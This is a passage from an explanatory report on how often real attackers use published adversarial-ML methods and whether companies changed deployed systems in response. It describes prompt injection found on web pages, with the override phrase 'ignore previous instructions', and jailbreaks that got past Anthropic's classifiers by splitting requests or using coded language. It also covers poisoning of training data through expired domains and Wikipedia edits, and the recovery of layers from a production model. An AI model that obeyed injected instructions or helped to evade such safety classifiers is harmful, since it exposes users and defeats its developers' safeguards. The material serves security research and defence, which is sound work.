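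Waiting for attacks before building defences does the least harm when a company runs the model on its own computers. If someone publishes a jailbreak, the company can retrain the model or add a filter, and every user gets the repaired version. If a jailbreak succeeds 1,000 times a day and the company stops it after three days, it will have succeeded 3,000 times. If each success does little harm, it may be reasonable to wait for attacks and respond as they appear.

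Relying on later repairs is riskier when a single successful attack does lasting harm. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues describe an assistant that reads and writes a user's emails, and an attacker who sends the assistant text that makes it leak those emails. A later repair protects other users but does not recover the leaked emails. The company also has to notice the attack before it can begin a repair, and it may receive no complaint after a successful theft.

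Waiting for defences can do a lot of harm when a model's weights are published. The developer can fix the next version, but has no way to stop people who keep the old one from using the same jailbreak. If it succeeds 1,000 times a day, it will succeed 365,000 times in a year.

The known ways to make published weights safe in advance are weak. The fine-tuning defences that Carlini's group tested failed. A developer can leave dangerous subjects out of the training data, but Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that a capable model might learn a missing subject from a textbook included in the prompt. He said Gemini had answered exercises in a language with almost no speakers after being given a book about it. Cryptographers are studying a way to let people run a program but not inspect it, but he said the method was far from ready for models of this size.

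Carlini thought that open publication had so far been good for security, and he worried about a few companies holding too much power. He did not conclude that developers should keep their weights private, but he was concerned that people might make that decision on false technical assumptions, for instance by requiring developers to use a defence that does not work. Someone has to test such a defence before the weights are public, using the models available at the time.

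## Do real attackers use the methods that researchers publish?

Testing a defence early protects people only if someone would otherwise have attacked it. Attackers have many ways to defeat a product that contains a model, and sorting these attacks into four kinds makes the evidence easier to weigh.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Uses the derivatives of a model to compute a harmful change to an input |
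| Automated querying | Runs a program that collects many of a product's answers, then uses them to improve the attack or train a substitute |
| Written by hand | Makes or alters an input from guesswork or knowledge of the trade |
| Ignoring the model | Exploits something else, such as a badly configured server or a flaw in ordinary code |

If an attacker uses a product's answers to train a substitute model, the attack counts here as automated querying, even if the attacker then computes gradients on that model. Attacks written by hand include images and files as well as text.

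It also matters who attacks. Researchers who break a product show that criminals could do the same, but not that criminals do.

### Spam on Facebook

Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's owner, Meta, describe how Facebook fights spam. A post has to get past four layers of defence. The first detects scripts and bots, so it also blocks anyone who sends many variants of a post in a short time. The second checks whether the person has a legitimate right to post, because most malicious activity comes from fake or stolen accounts. The third checks whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's, including how fast it acts and how it interacts with other accounts. Only the last examines the post's content. It contains the deep-learning models, such as nudity and hate-speech detectors, that research papers typically attack.

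Suppose each of the four layers independently lets through half of a spammer's posts, so that one post in 16 gets past all of them. A perfect gradient-based attack on the content model would raise that only to one in eight, and the spammer would gain just as much from a perfect way past any other layer.

The layers also make automated querying less useful, because a blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer stopped them. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, or wait before acting, and it may respond differently to the same post at different times. Spammers therefore have good reasons to avoid both gradient-based attacks and mass querying, but the case study describes Facebook's defences and gives no figures for how often spammers try each method.

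### Phishing pages that confused a detector

To find out what attackers do, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reports of AI failures. In August 2022 it held over 1,600 reports, of which two matched a search for "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". Gartner, a research firm, had predicted in 2020 that 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples by 2022.

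They then examined the records of a commercial phishing detector, which used several image classifiers to recognise things like company logos and login forms. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 to human analysts because its scores for them were uncertain. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that might have been adversarial examples.

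Attackers seem to have applied all the techniques on those 100 pages by hand. The most common, used on 25 pages, was to change how the company's name appeared in its logo. They blurred the logo on 23 pages and used cropping on 20. They left out the company's name on 16 pages and the logo on 13. Some pages combined several techniques. Phishers have used such tricks for decades to confuse software that reads text in images.

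However, the sample has a serious gap because it contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If a gradient-based attack had caused the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, analysts would not have received that page.

The researchers also could not be certain how an attacker had made any given page. They warn that it is extremely difficult to distinguish a computed attack from a good guess without asking the attacker. If they could always recognise a gradient-based attack, finding none among 100 pages would give 95% confidence that such attacks made up less than 3% of similar pages. They doubt that phishers use gradients mainly because simple tricks already work and cost less.

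### Attacks made in competitions

Competitions provide better records of how attackers worked. In the 2021 phishing competition described earlier, teams had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages without changing the pages' appearance. A page got past a detector if the detector gave it a phishing probability below 10%. Checking all ten pages once against all seven detectors took 70 queries, so the winners' 320 queries equaled fewer than five full checks.

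The winning team used the fewest queries but may have spent the most working hours on its attack. It had two members and finished on the last day, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished after 12 days, with 608 queries. All three leading teams relied on their knowledge of web pages. The fourth team sent 9,982 queries, probably with a program that needed little human effort.

The scoring favoured manual work because it rewarded teams for using few queries. The winners said they first considered training a copy of the detectors, but dropped the idea when they saw how few queries the leader had needed. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt parts of this account because the dates do not fit. In any case, criminals are not scored on their queries, so they might prefer the fourth team's method wherever an operator allows thousands of them.

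A 2020 malware competition had separate defence and attack rounds. The winning defence combined signatures of known malware with machine learning and a layer intended to catch attackers querying it. It stopped 77% of the malware that entrants submitted in the attack round. But the winners of that round got all their samples past every detector, including this one, by embedding each malicious program in another program. They noted that known, simple techniques had been enough.

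### Simple attacks on a deployed product

For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues worked inside a company, where they had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users and developed attacks on them. They concluded that attacks much simpler than adversarial examples were more likely at the time and just as hard to stop.

Many of the weaknesses were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. In one case, a model failed to reject an invalid input, so the models after it received data they were not designed to handle. An attacker could use this to compromise the whole system. This counts as an attack that ignores the model, because making each model more accurate would not remove the flaw.

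The researchers' own attacks rarely worked on the first attempt, even when they knew every component and all the model's parameters. They therefore suggested that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs. They also found that physical adversarial examples were unstable on video, coming close to the attacker's goal in some frames and far from it in others.

The judgment about which attacks are more probable comes from this experience of trying to break the systems, not from a count of criminal attacks. But it agrees with the view of Thorsten Eisenhofer, a researcher at the German information security centre CISPA. He told Theobald (2026), in *Our New Faculty Dr. Thorsten Eisenhofer Introduces Himself*, that attackers often target the system around a model and rarely control the model's input completely. For example, a malware writer controls a program, but other software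 turns that program into the numbers the model receives.

### Eight cases from the real world

Raff and colleagues examined eight attacks that their sources presented as practical or real, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. They counted an attack as real only if it took place outside academic research and involved someone who intended harm.

| Case | Kind of attack | Who carried it out |
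|---|---|---|
| Getting malware past Cylance's antivirus product | Written by hand | Outsiders who reported it |
| Copying a translation service | Automated querying | Academic researchers |
| Obtaining a face-recognition service's data and code | Ignoring the model | Outsiders who reported it |
| Defeating face recognition with a printed patch on a hat | Gradient-based | Academic researchers |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | Automated querying | Outsiders who reported it |
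| Passing a face check at a Chinese tax office | Written by hand | Criminals |
| Copying Google's search results | Ignoring the model | Microsoft, according to Google; Microsoft disputed the account |
| Defeating speaker recognition with a recorded sound | Gradient-based | Academic researchers |

The only clear crime is the tax-office fraud described earlier. The criminals used machine-learning software to make fake video that imitated real people, but they did not compute a change that exploited the face-recognition model. The fraud therefore fits best with attacks written by hand.

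Both gradient-based attacks had practical problems. The patch on the hat was much less effective against other face-recognition models, and any guard who saw such a large printed sticker would suspect the wearer of hiding something. The attack on speaker recognition seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance between speaker and microphone.

The attacks that used automated queries also achieved less than they seemed to. Researchers copied a translation service, but only for one pair of languages. Raff and colleagues estimate that a full copy would require more than 5,000 repetitions, at which point a thief might as well build a new service. In the Proofpoint case, outsiders trained a substitute for the filter using information it added to emails, but other parts of the company's detection system still worked.

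The list probably understates how often people attack by hand. Raff and colleagues left out attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist messages.

Raff and colleagues point out that the outsiders in the Cylance case had rediscovered an attack on spam filters that Lowd and Meek published in 2005, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate mail. An attacker can therefore arrive at a published method without reading the paper. Even so, Cylance could have learned of the attack from the literature.

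### The missing criminal use of gradients

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (January 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda reported a "striking absence" of documented cases in which attackers had used gradient-based methods to cause harm in production systems. By their count, more than 18,000 works had cited the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, and over 7,700 of those discussed adversarial examples in image classification. People who tried to fool vision systems usually did something simple, such as wearing a mask.

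One explanation is that attackers have easier options. Raff and colleagues note that malware writers can use ready-made "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents and evade antivirus products without any machine learning. Someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can alter the medical record, which takes much less effort than altering the scan so that a model misreads it. Limited knowledge also weakens attacks: Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those who knew everything about the model.

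Phishing is a case where a new capability may matter less than researchers expect. Language models can write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. Another organisation's count fell suddenly in 2023, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the email was probably not what limited phishers, though they accept that criminals may just be slow to adopt the technology. Similarly, a better adversarial example helps an attacker only if the model is the main obstacle.

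Lukošiūtė and Swanda also warn that the risk may change as vision models gain more direct control over physical systems. Cars that read road signs are an early test of whether it does.

### Published attacks on traffic signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested whether published gradient-based attacks worked on cars that people can buy. They chose three attacks that use printed stickers or posters to hide a sign from a model. They followed each published method to compute the patterns on two publicly available models, without any knowledge of the cars' software.

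The researchers tested four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which made five combinations of car and sign. They tested each combination with three attacks and two models for computing the patterns, for a total of 30 tests. They repeated each test three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons.

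The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 tests and succeeded every time in the other two. Their success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks designed for one model were tried on another. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because earlier researchers generally counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

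Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition. One came from an attack that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, even though its inventors had shown it working on an unnamed commercial vehicle. Success on one model of car is therefore a poor predictor of success on another, but a published attack can work reliably on a real product.

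Wang and colleagues propose that the attacks often fail because many cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to each car for one to three seconds, removed it, and waited up to a minute. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign when they drove past where it had stood. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise it.

Suppose a car has five independent chances to recognise a sign, and an attack fools the model half the time. The attack hides the sign only if it works all five times:

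0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

An attack that makes the car see a false sign needs to work only once:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Memory therefore protects a car against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to false ones, which the tests on the cars did not cover. Memory also cannot explain all the results, because two attacks succeeded on a car that remembered stop signs, while every attack failed on the car that did not remember them. Other differences between the cars must matter too.

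These tests are demonstrations by researchers, not examples of malicious use. They do weaken one explanation for the absence of malicious use, that gradient-based attacks never work outside a laboratory.

### Instructions hidden in web pages

Attacks on language models need much less expertise, because anyone who can write a web page can attempt prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". After removing tutorials, news articles and other harmless matches, it found 12,075 injected instructions on 285 sites, or about one site in 87,000. It found another 3,312 through two search engines for internet-connected computers.

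People appear to have written the instructions by hand and then copied them, since 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. Many were not criminal. Site operators had placed 81% of the instructions from the main search on their own sites. Across the whole collection, about 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to manipulate reputations. The most common template was an instruction to return random numbers.

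The instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 language models were asked to summarise a page containing such an instruction. Smaller models followed the instruction up to 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept the markup that shows its structure. Even a 1% rate could be harmful if many people's assistants read the same page and a single success did serious damage.

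Google published a similar scan in April 2026. It covered blogs, forums and other static sites but not social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that the scan found pranks, helpful guidance, attempts to influence search results and efforts to keep AI agents away, as well as some malicious attacks.

Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* reports that a small number of the instructions tried to get an AI system to send private data, such as login keys. Google's researchers did not find many of the more advanced prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. They took this as a sign that "attackers have yet not productionized this research at scale". So even where attackers and researchers both write prompts by hand, attackers had apparently not widely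 adopted the best published ones.

Neither scan can show whether the January 2025 claim about gradients still holds, because both searched for known patterns of wording, and a prompt computed with gradients may not contain any familiar phrase. Khodayari and colleagues considered flagging text to which a language model assigns a low probability. This might catch such prompts, but it needed too much computation to run on more than a billion pages.

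### Demonstrations and misuse of language models

Researchers have reported much higher success rates for prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites tests in which attacks on three commercial coding assistants, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. But results depend heavily on the test. In the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), direct orders to ignore an agent's rules succeeded in 3.4% of about 50,000 attempts. Instructions hidden in material that looked legitimate succeeded at the same rate over about 103,000 attempts.

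These figures come from different agents, tasks and definitions of success, so the gap between them does not measure the attackers' skill. A researcher can choose one product and adapt the attack until it works, but someone who leaves a general instruction on a web page does not know which model will read it or for what task. The demonstrations are therefore better evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve, and the scans are better evidence of what people were trying at the time.

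The main evidence on misuse through ordinary chat comes from the companies that run the models. Lukošiūtė and Swanda draw on reports by OpenAI and Google, which describe attackers asking assistants technical questions, getting help with faulty code and looking up known weaknesses in software. Attackers write these requests by hand, and many may need no jailbreak. When the researchers put 100 realistic requests of this kind to leading models, the models usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. A jailbreak is useful only for requests that a model would otherwise refuse, so a count of harmful conversations would overstate how often attackers use one.

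This evidence could soon be out of date. Eisenhofer told Theobald that he expected "a real wave of attacks" once language models were deeply integrated and could interact with other systems. An injected instruction that now spoils a summary could then make the model send an email or move money.

### Why few reports are weak evidence

If most gradient-based attacks became public, the lack of reports about them would be strong evidence that attackers rarely use them. But for an attack to become public, the operator has to notice it, investigate it closely enough to identify the method, and publish the result.

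Suppose operators notice one gradient-based attack in five, identify the method in one in ten of those, and publish one in five of the cases they identify. These rates are invented, but with them the public learns of only one attack in 250. After 100 attacks, the chance that nobody has published a single case is

(1 − 1/250)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%

After 1,000 attacks, the chance that none has been reported falls to about 2%. A lack of reports is therefore much better evidence against widespread use than against a few careful attacks.

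Investigators are also more likely to notice attacks made by hand than attacks computed by an algorithm, so counts of known attacks will tend to overstate the share made by hand. A person can see a blurred logo in a screenshot, and a program can search the web for "ignore previous instructions", but a small computed change may leave a page looking normal.

Companies often prefer to remain anonymous even when researchers find the weakness. Wang and colleagues agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which cars they tested, and Apruzzese and colleagues do not name the company whose phishing detector they studied. A company that suffers a criminal attack has at least as much reason not to disclose it.

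The more convincing reason to think that criminals seldom use gradient-based attacks is that easier methods still work. That reason would weaken if companies blocked the easier methods or if free software made gradient-based attacks just as easy.

Operators could answer much of this question with data they already hold or could collect. Investigators would need a random sample of the inputs that a product accepted, and later complaints from victims, because a sample of cases the model was unsure about leaves out the most successful attacks. They would also need the version of the model that classified those inputs and the original files, because a screenshot can lose the small changes an attacker made.

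With these, investigators could compare an altered logo with the official one and test whether the change follows the model's gradient. In the earlier linear example, the deliberate attack had 100 times the effect of typical random changes, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. An attack computed on a substitute model would follow the product's gradient less closely, so investigators would also have to compare the change with the gradients of several likely substitutes.

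Query records would help identify automated attacks, which should appear as long series of nearly identical inputs from one account or a group of linked accounts. An attacker who practised on a purchased copy of the product would leave no such series, but the operator might still have the file that got through, and investigators could test it. Operators would also have to count attempts, successes and losses for each kind of attack, because a rare method may still cause most of the damage.

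## Has published research changed deployed systems?

Published research can protect people from attacks that have not happened yet, but only if companies act on it. Companies' responses are easier to check than attackers' behavior, because some companies have confirmed flaws that researchers reported and described their repairs. Research has had a practical effect if the operator of a deployed system confirmed the flaw and responded with a change that reduced the harm.

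A repair's effect on harm is the hardest part to establish. If nobody has used an attack yet, there are no losses to compare before and after the repair. The usual substitute is to test whether the attack succeeds less often or requires more resources after the repair. A good result is weaker evidence of reduced harm if attackers can easily switch to another method.

### A file-type model in Gmail

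Gmail scans attachments for malware, but the most advanced scanners are too slow to run on every file. Gmail first runs a quick check for signatures of known malware. Other software then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Magika, a neural network that Google developed and published, is one of the tools that identify the type.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, the model that identifies a file's type so that Gmail can send it to the right malware scanner, instead of the scanners themselves. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF goes to a scanner that was not built to detect it. Gmail used the same weights that Google had published, so anyone had white-box access to Magika.

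Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, from the beginning, middle and end. To choose which bytes to change, the researchers adapted the gradient-based attack that Zou and colleagues had developed for language models. When they could change any byte, five changes were enough to make Magika misclassify 90% of files. Such changes can break a file, so they also tested changing only bytes that do not affect how the file works, such as those in comments. Across seven common file types, 13 changes were enough 90% of the time, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

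These rates are for Magika alone, and Gmail has other checks. To get a malicious PDF through the whole system, the researchers also had to remove its file extension and get it past older tools that identify file types. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus products did not detect, and Gmail delivered it to another of their accounts. This proves that such an attack could get through, but one delivery is not enough to estimate a success rate for the whole system. Some people would also hesitate to open a file without an extension.

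The researchers then looked for a defence. Google could keep a private version of the model for Gmail, but an attacker could still train substitutes for it, so the researchers tested several ways to make that version different.

| Change to the private model | Result |
|---|---|
| Retraining it from a different random start | Ten changed bytes fooled it 35% of the time, and more often when the attacker trained several substitutes |
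| Reading different parts of the file | With enough substitutes, the attack succeeded over 90% of the time |
| Adversarial training against 15 changed bytes | Accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to below 90% |
| Scrambling the bytes with a secret key | Fifty changed bytes fooled it 20% of the time |

The last method uses one round of AES, an encryption standard. AES normally scrambles data over many rounds, but more rounds made Magika much less accurate. A single round left enough of a pattern for the model to learn from, yet an attacker without the key could not train a close substitute, even by training 512 models with other keys. The method adds less than a microsecond per file. It also follows the cryptographic principle described earlier, since the defence relies on a secret key.

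Google put this defence into Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of the attacks in their paper still work there. The case meets all three conditions, if a lower success rate in tests counts as less harm. The protection is still limited, because malware writers have no reason to stop at 50 bytes, and an attacker who can query the live system does better than one who relies on substitutes. Even at a 20% success rate, an attacker who can send many different files needs about five, on average, to get one past Magika.

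All the researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind when they did the study, so it is good evidence that a company can use published methods to secure its own product, but weaker evidence that companies respond to papers by outsiders.

### Recovering part of a secret language model

Companies that sell access to language models often keep the weights secret, and sometimes the models' size too. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered some of this information from the models' answers.

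To choose the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model first computes an internal list of h numbers, called the hidden state. Its final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary:

scores = W × hidden state

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while h, a model's hidden dimension, is usually a few thousand. Every list of token scores is a weighted sum of the same h columns of the output matrix W. Suppose h is 2 and the vocabulary has five tokens. Each answer is then a list of five scores, and each is a mixture of the same two columns. Once an attacker has two answers that are not multiples of each other, any further answer is a combination of those two. An attacker can therefore learn h by collecting answers until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The same answers also reveal W, except that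 its columns may be mixed together in an unknown way.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the final layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. It showed that the models' hidden dimensions, the widths of their internal representations, were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also revealed the hidden dimensions of versions of GPT-3.5, which the paper withheld at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed that the sizes were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

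This meets the first two conditions, but it is doubtful that there was any harm to reduce. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the final layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers. They wanted to show that model stealing could work on the largest commercial models.

Preventing the attack can also restrict customers. The attack used an option that lets them raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, which some of them need to control the model's output. The researchers suggested that companies could stop customers from combining this option with another that displays probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. For one version of GPT-3.5, the estimated cost of recovering the final layer would rise from $2,000 to $20,000, which a rival company could easily afford.

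### Training data that changes after collection

Many image datasets for training models contain only web addresses and captions, because storing the images would take too much space or raise legal problems. People who train a model on one download the images themselves, perhaps years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can put a different image at the old address.

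*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten such datasets. For $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. When the researchers replaced only 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it, the model misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. They also bought some of the expired domains, without serving any images from them, and counted over 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

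Cryptographic hashes already offered a remedy. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. If a collection's maintainers publish a hash for each image, a download program can discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Two of the ten collections already had hashes, though most download programs ignored them. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the other eight collections added hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the program most people used to download these collections.

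How much this reduced the risk depends on how many people turn the check on. Some may leave it off because it also rejects images that have merely been resized or saved in another format. Of the 3.3 million images originally in the Conceptual Captions collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would therefore discard 62% of the available images, probably almost all of them harmless. Carlini and colleagues examined two collections for signs of the attack and found no evidence that anyone had carried it out.

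"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" described a weakness in the way Wikipedia publishes complete copies of its articles, which developers use to train language models. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit made just before an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. The copying schedule was predictable enough that an attacker could have poisoned an estimated 6.5% of English articles, if Wikipedia did not block the edits in some other way.

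Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the flaw. Carlini and colleagues proposed waiting a day before finalising each copy, so that it could include moderators' corrections. They estimated that moderators undo 50% of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day. They do not report that Wikimedia adopted the proposal, so on their evidence this part of the research meets only the first condition.

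### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic built a broader defence, intended to stop whole classes of jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks Claude's answer as Claude produces it. Either can stop the conversation. The developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and use language models to generate training examples from it. They then add translated, reworded and jailbroken versions of these examples.

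The system is meant to stop only universal jailbreaks that would help people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The figures below for testing hours, refusals and cost are Anthropic's own.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It estimates that they spent 4,720 hours on this red teaming (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all of them. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody succeeded on all ten questions.

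The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. Anthropic then developed a more practical version, which increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, this version blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for Claude alone. However, the red teamers had spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not this version.

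Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, criticised the contest's goal. Willison thought that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that making such a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert needs reliable help with most of them. Their most successful red teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If each step has an independent 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting one for all of ten steps is

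0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

This probably makes the defence look better than it is, because an attacker can try again, use partial answers, or find the missing steps elsewhere.

### Later breaks and a cheaper successor

In February 2025, Anthropic held a week-long, eight-level public jailbreak challenge. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and that four teams earned $55,000 in total. One of the teams passed every level with a universal jailbreak. That May, Anthropic began a new bug bounty programme for breaking the classifiers on Claude Opus 4, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

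*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two ways people got past the older classifiers. Some split a forbidden request into pieces that looked harmless. Others got Claude to answer in coded language, which looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. These methods also made Claude less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, one attack reduced its accuracy from 74% to 32%, and another to 49%. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect that attackers could find methods that weaken the answers less.

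Their first improvement was an "exchange" classifier, which reads each answer together with the question. This took more compute, so they added a lighter classifier that checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which works like the linear classifier described earlier except that its inputs are numbers from inside Claude instead of pixels. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

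The table compares the versions. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
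| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in cost is large and clear. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in 2025. However, the older system in their table had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the improvement over that system was much smaller.

The evidence of greater robustness is weaker, because the red teamers found so few serious jailbreaks. At the older system's rate, they would have found about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. If jailbreaks turned up independently at that rate, the red teamers would still have had a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final version may well be more robust, but this comparison alone does not establish it.

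Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. But participants in the reward programme had also found none for the two-classifier version, while experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in such a programme is therefore limited evidence that none exists. In 2026, Willison noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found one for Claude Mythos, a later model.

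Some of the ideas in these systems came from earlier research. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifiers on known jailbreak methods, much as adversarial training uses attacked inputs. They also had a language model invent new attacks, a technique from a 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues. The classifier that reads Claude's answers helps stop the attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Alain and Bengio proposed the linear probe in 2016 for a different purpose, to understand the layers inside a network.

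Anthropic acknowledged that people could jailbreak its models, deployed classifiers, and reduced the success rate of known attacks in its own tests. Nobody outside the company can tell from these results how many people the classifiers stopped from getting dangerous help.

### What practitioners say

Large AI companies have staff who follow this research, but many other organisations do not. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) summarises several older studies of practitioners. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 practitioners and found little awareness of threats to security and privacy, because the practitioners prioritised making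 products work.

Bieringer and colleagues found that some practitioners at small companies thought attacks on models were important, while others had not heard of them or were not worried. Participants often did not clearly distinguish these attacks from ordinary security problems. In 2023, Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people and found that a main obstacle to awareness was a lack of exposure to the field and its tools.

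Engineers' low awareness of attacks suggests that publishing a paper is often not enough to reach the people who could act on it. In the Gmail, model-stealing and dataset cases, the researchers either worked for the operator or contacted it directly. Low awareness does not show that the research is useless, because engineers who have not heard of an attack have not judged it unimportant.

Kakkad and colleagues also surveyed 12 professionals, recruiting some through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and others through a university's alumni network. Respondents with a background in security tended to be more concerned about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference.

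That contrast is fragile because, with only 12 people, one or two different answers could have changed which results were significant. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if there were none, is below 0.05. The p-values were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two measures of security background, and 0.056 and 0.101 for the two measures of machine-learning background.

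The survey is also too small, and its participants too different from those in the older studies, to show whether priorities have changed since companies deployed language models. Companies' actions are better evidence, at least for the largest developers. Anthropic paid $95,000 in rewards and fees in its first programme. OpenAI has described a similar defence for its models, in which a quick check for dangerous topics selects conversations for closer examination. By contrast, in the 2022 discussion described earlier, a security company's head of AI asked why adversarial examples should be a priority at all.

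These developers offer language models to the public, so anyone can attack them by typing a prompt. A bank that uses a model to detect fraud may have no more reason to worry about adversarial examples now than it had in 2020. Repeating the interviews in Kumar's study with similar organisations would show whether priorities have changed more widely.

### Defences that companies keep private

Companies rarely publish their defences in full. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of the classifiers to keep them secure. Nasr and colleagues could not share the training data for Magika because it was proprietary, and they withheld their attack code in case criminals used it. The 2024 model-stealing paper describes the changes at OpenAI and Google only in general terms.

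This secrecy could distort the record in either direction. If a company reads a paper and quietly repairs its product, outsiders cannot count the repair, so the known cases may understate the influence of research. But a company has more reason to approve a paper about a flaw it has repaired than one about a flaw it has left open. Google let Nasr and colleagues publish after they had worked with its engineers on a defence. The published cases may therefore make companies look more responsive than they are.

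Outside testing can help because it does not require a company to publish its design. Cunningham and colleagues thank two government AI institutes, one British and one American, and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking versions of the classifiers, but do not report these groups' results separately. Readers therefore cannot compare those results with Anthropic's own figures.

### Changes that might have come anyway

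When a company changes a system after a paper appears, the paper may not be the reason. The model-stealing case shows this most clearly, because Finlayson and colleagues found the same flaw as Carlini and colleagues at about the same time. If Carlini and colleagues had never published, OpenAI and Google would probably have learned of the flaw from Finlayson's group. This reduces the credit due to any single paper, but not to research on model stealing as a whole.

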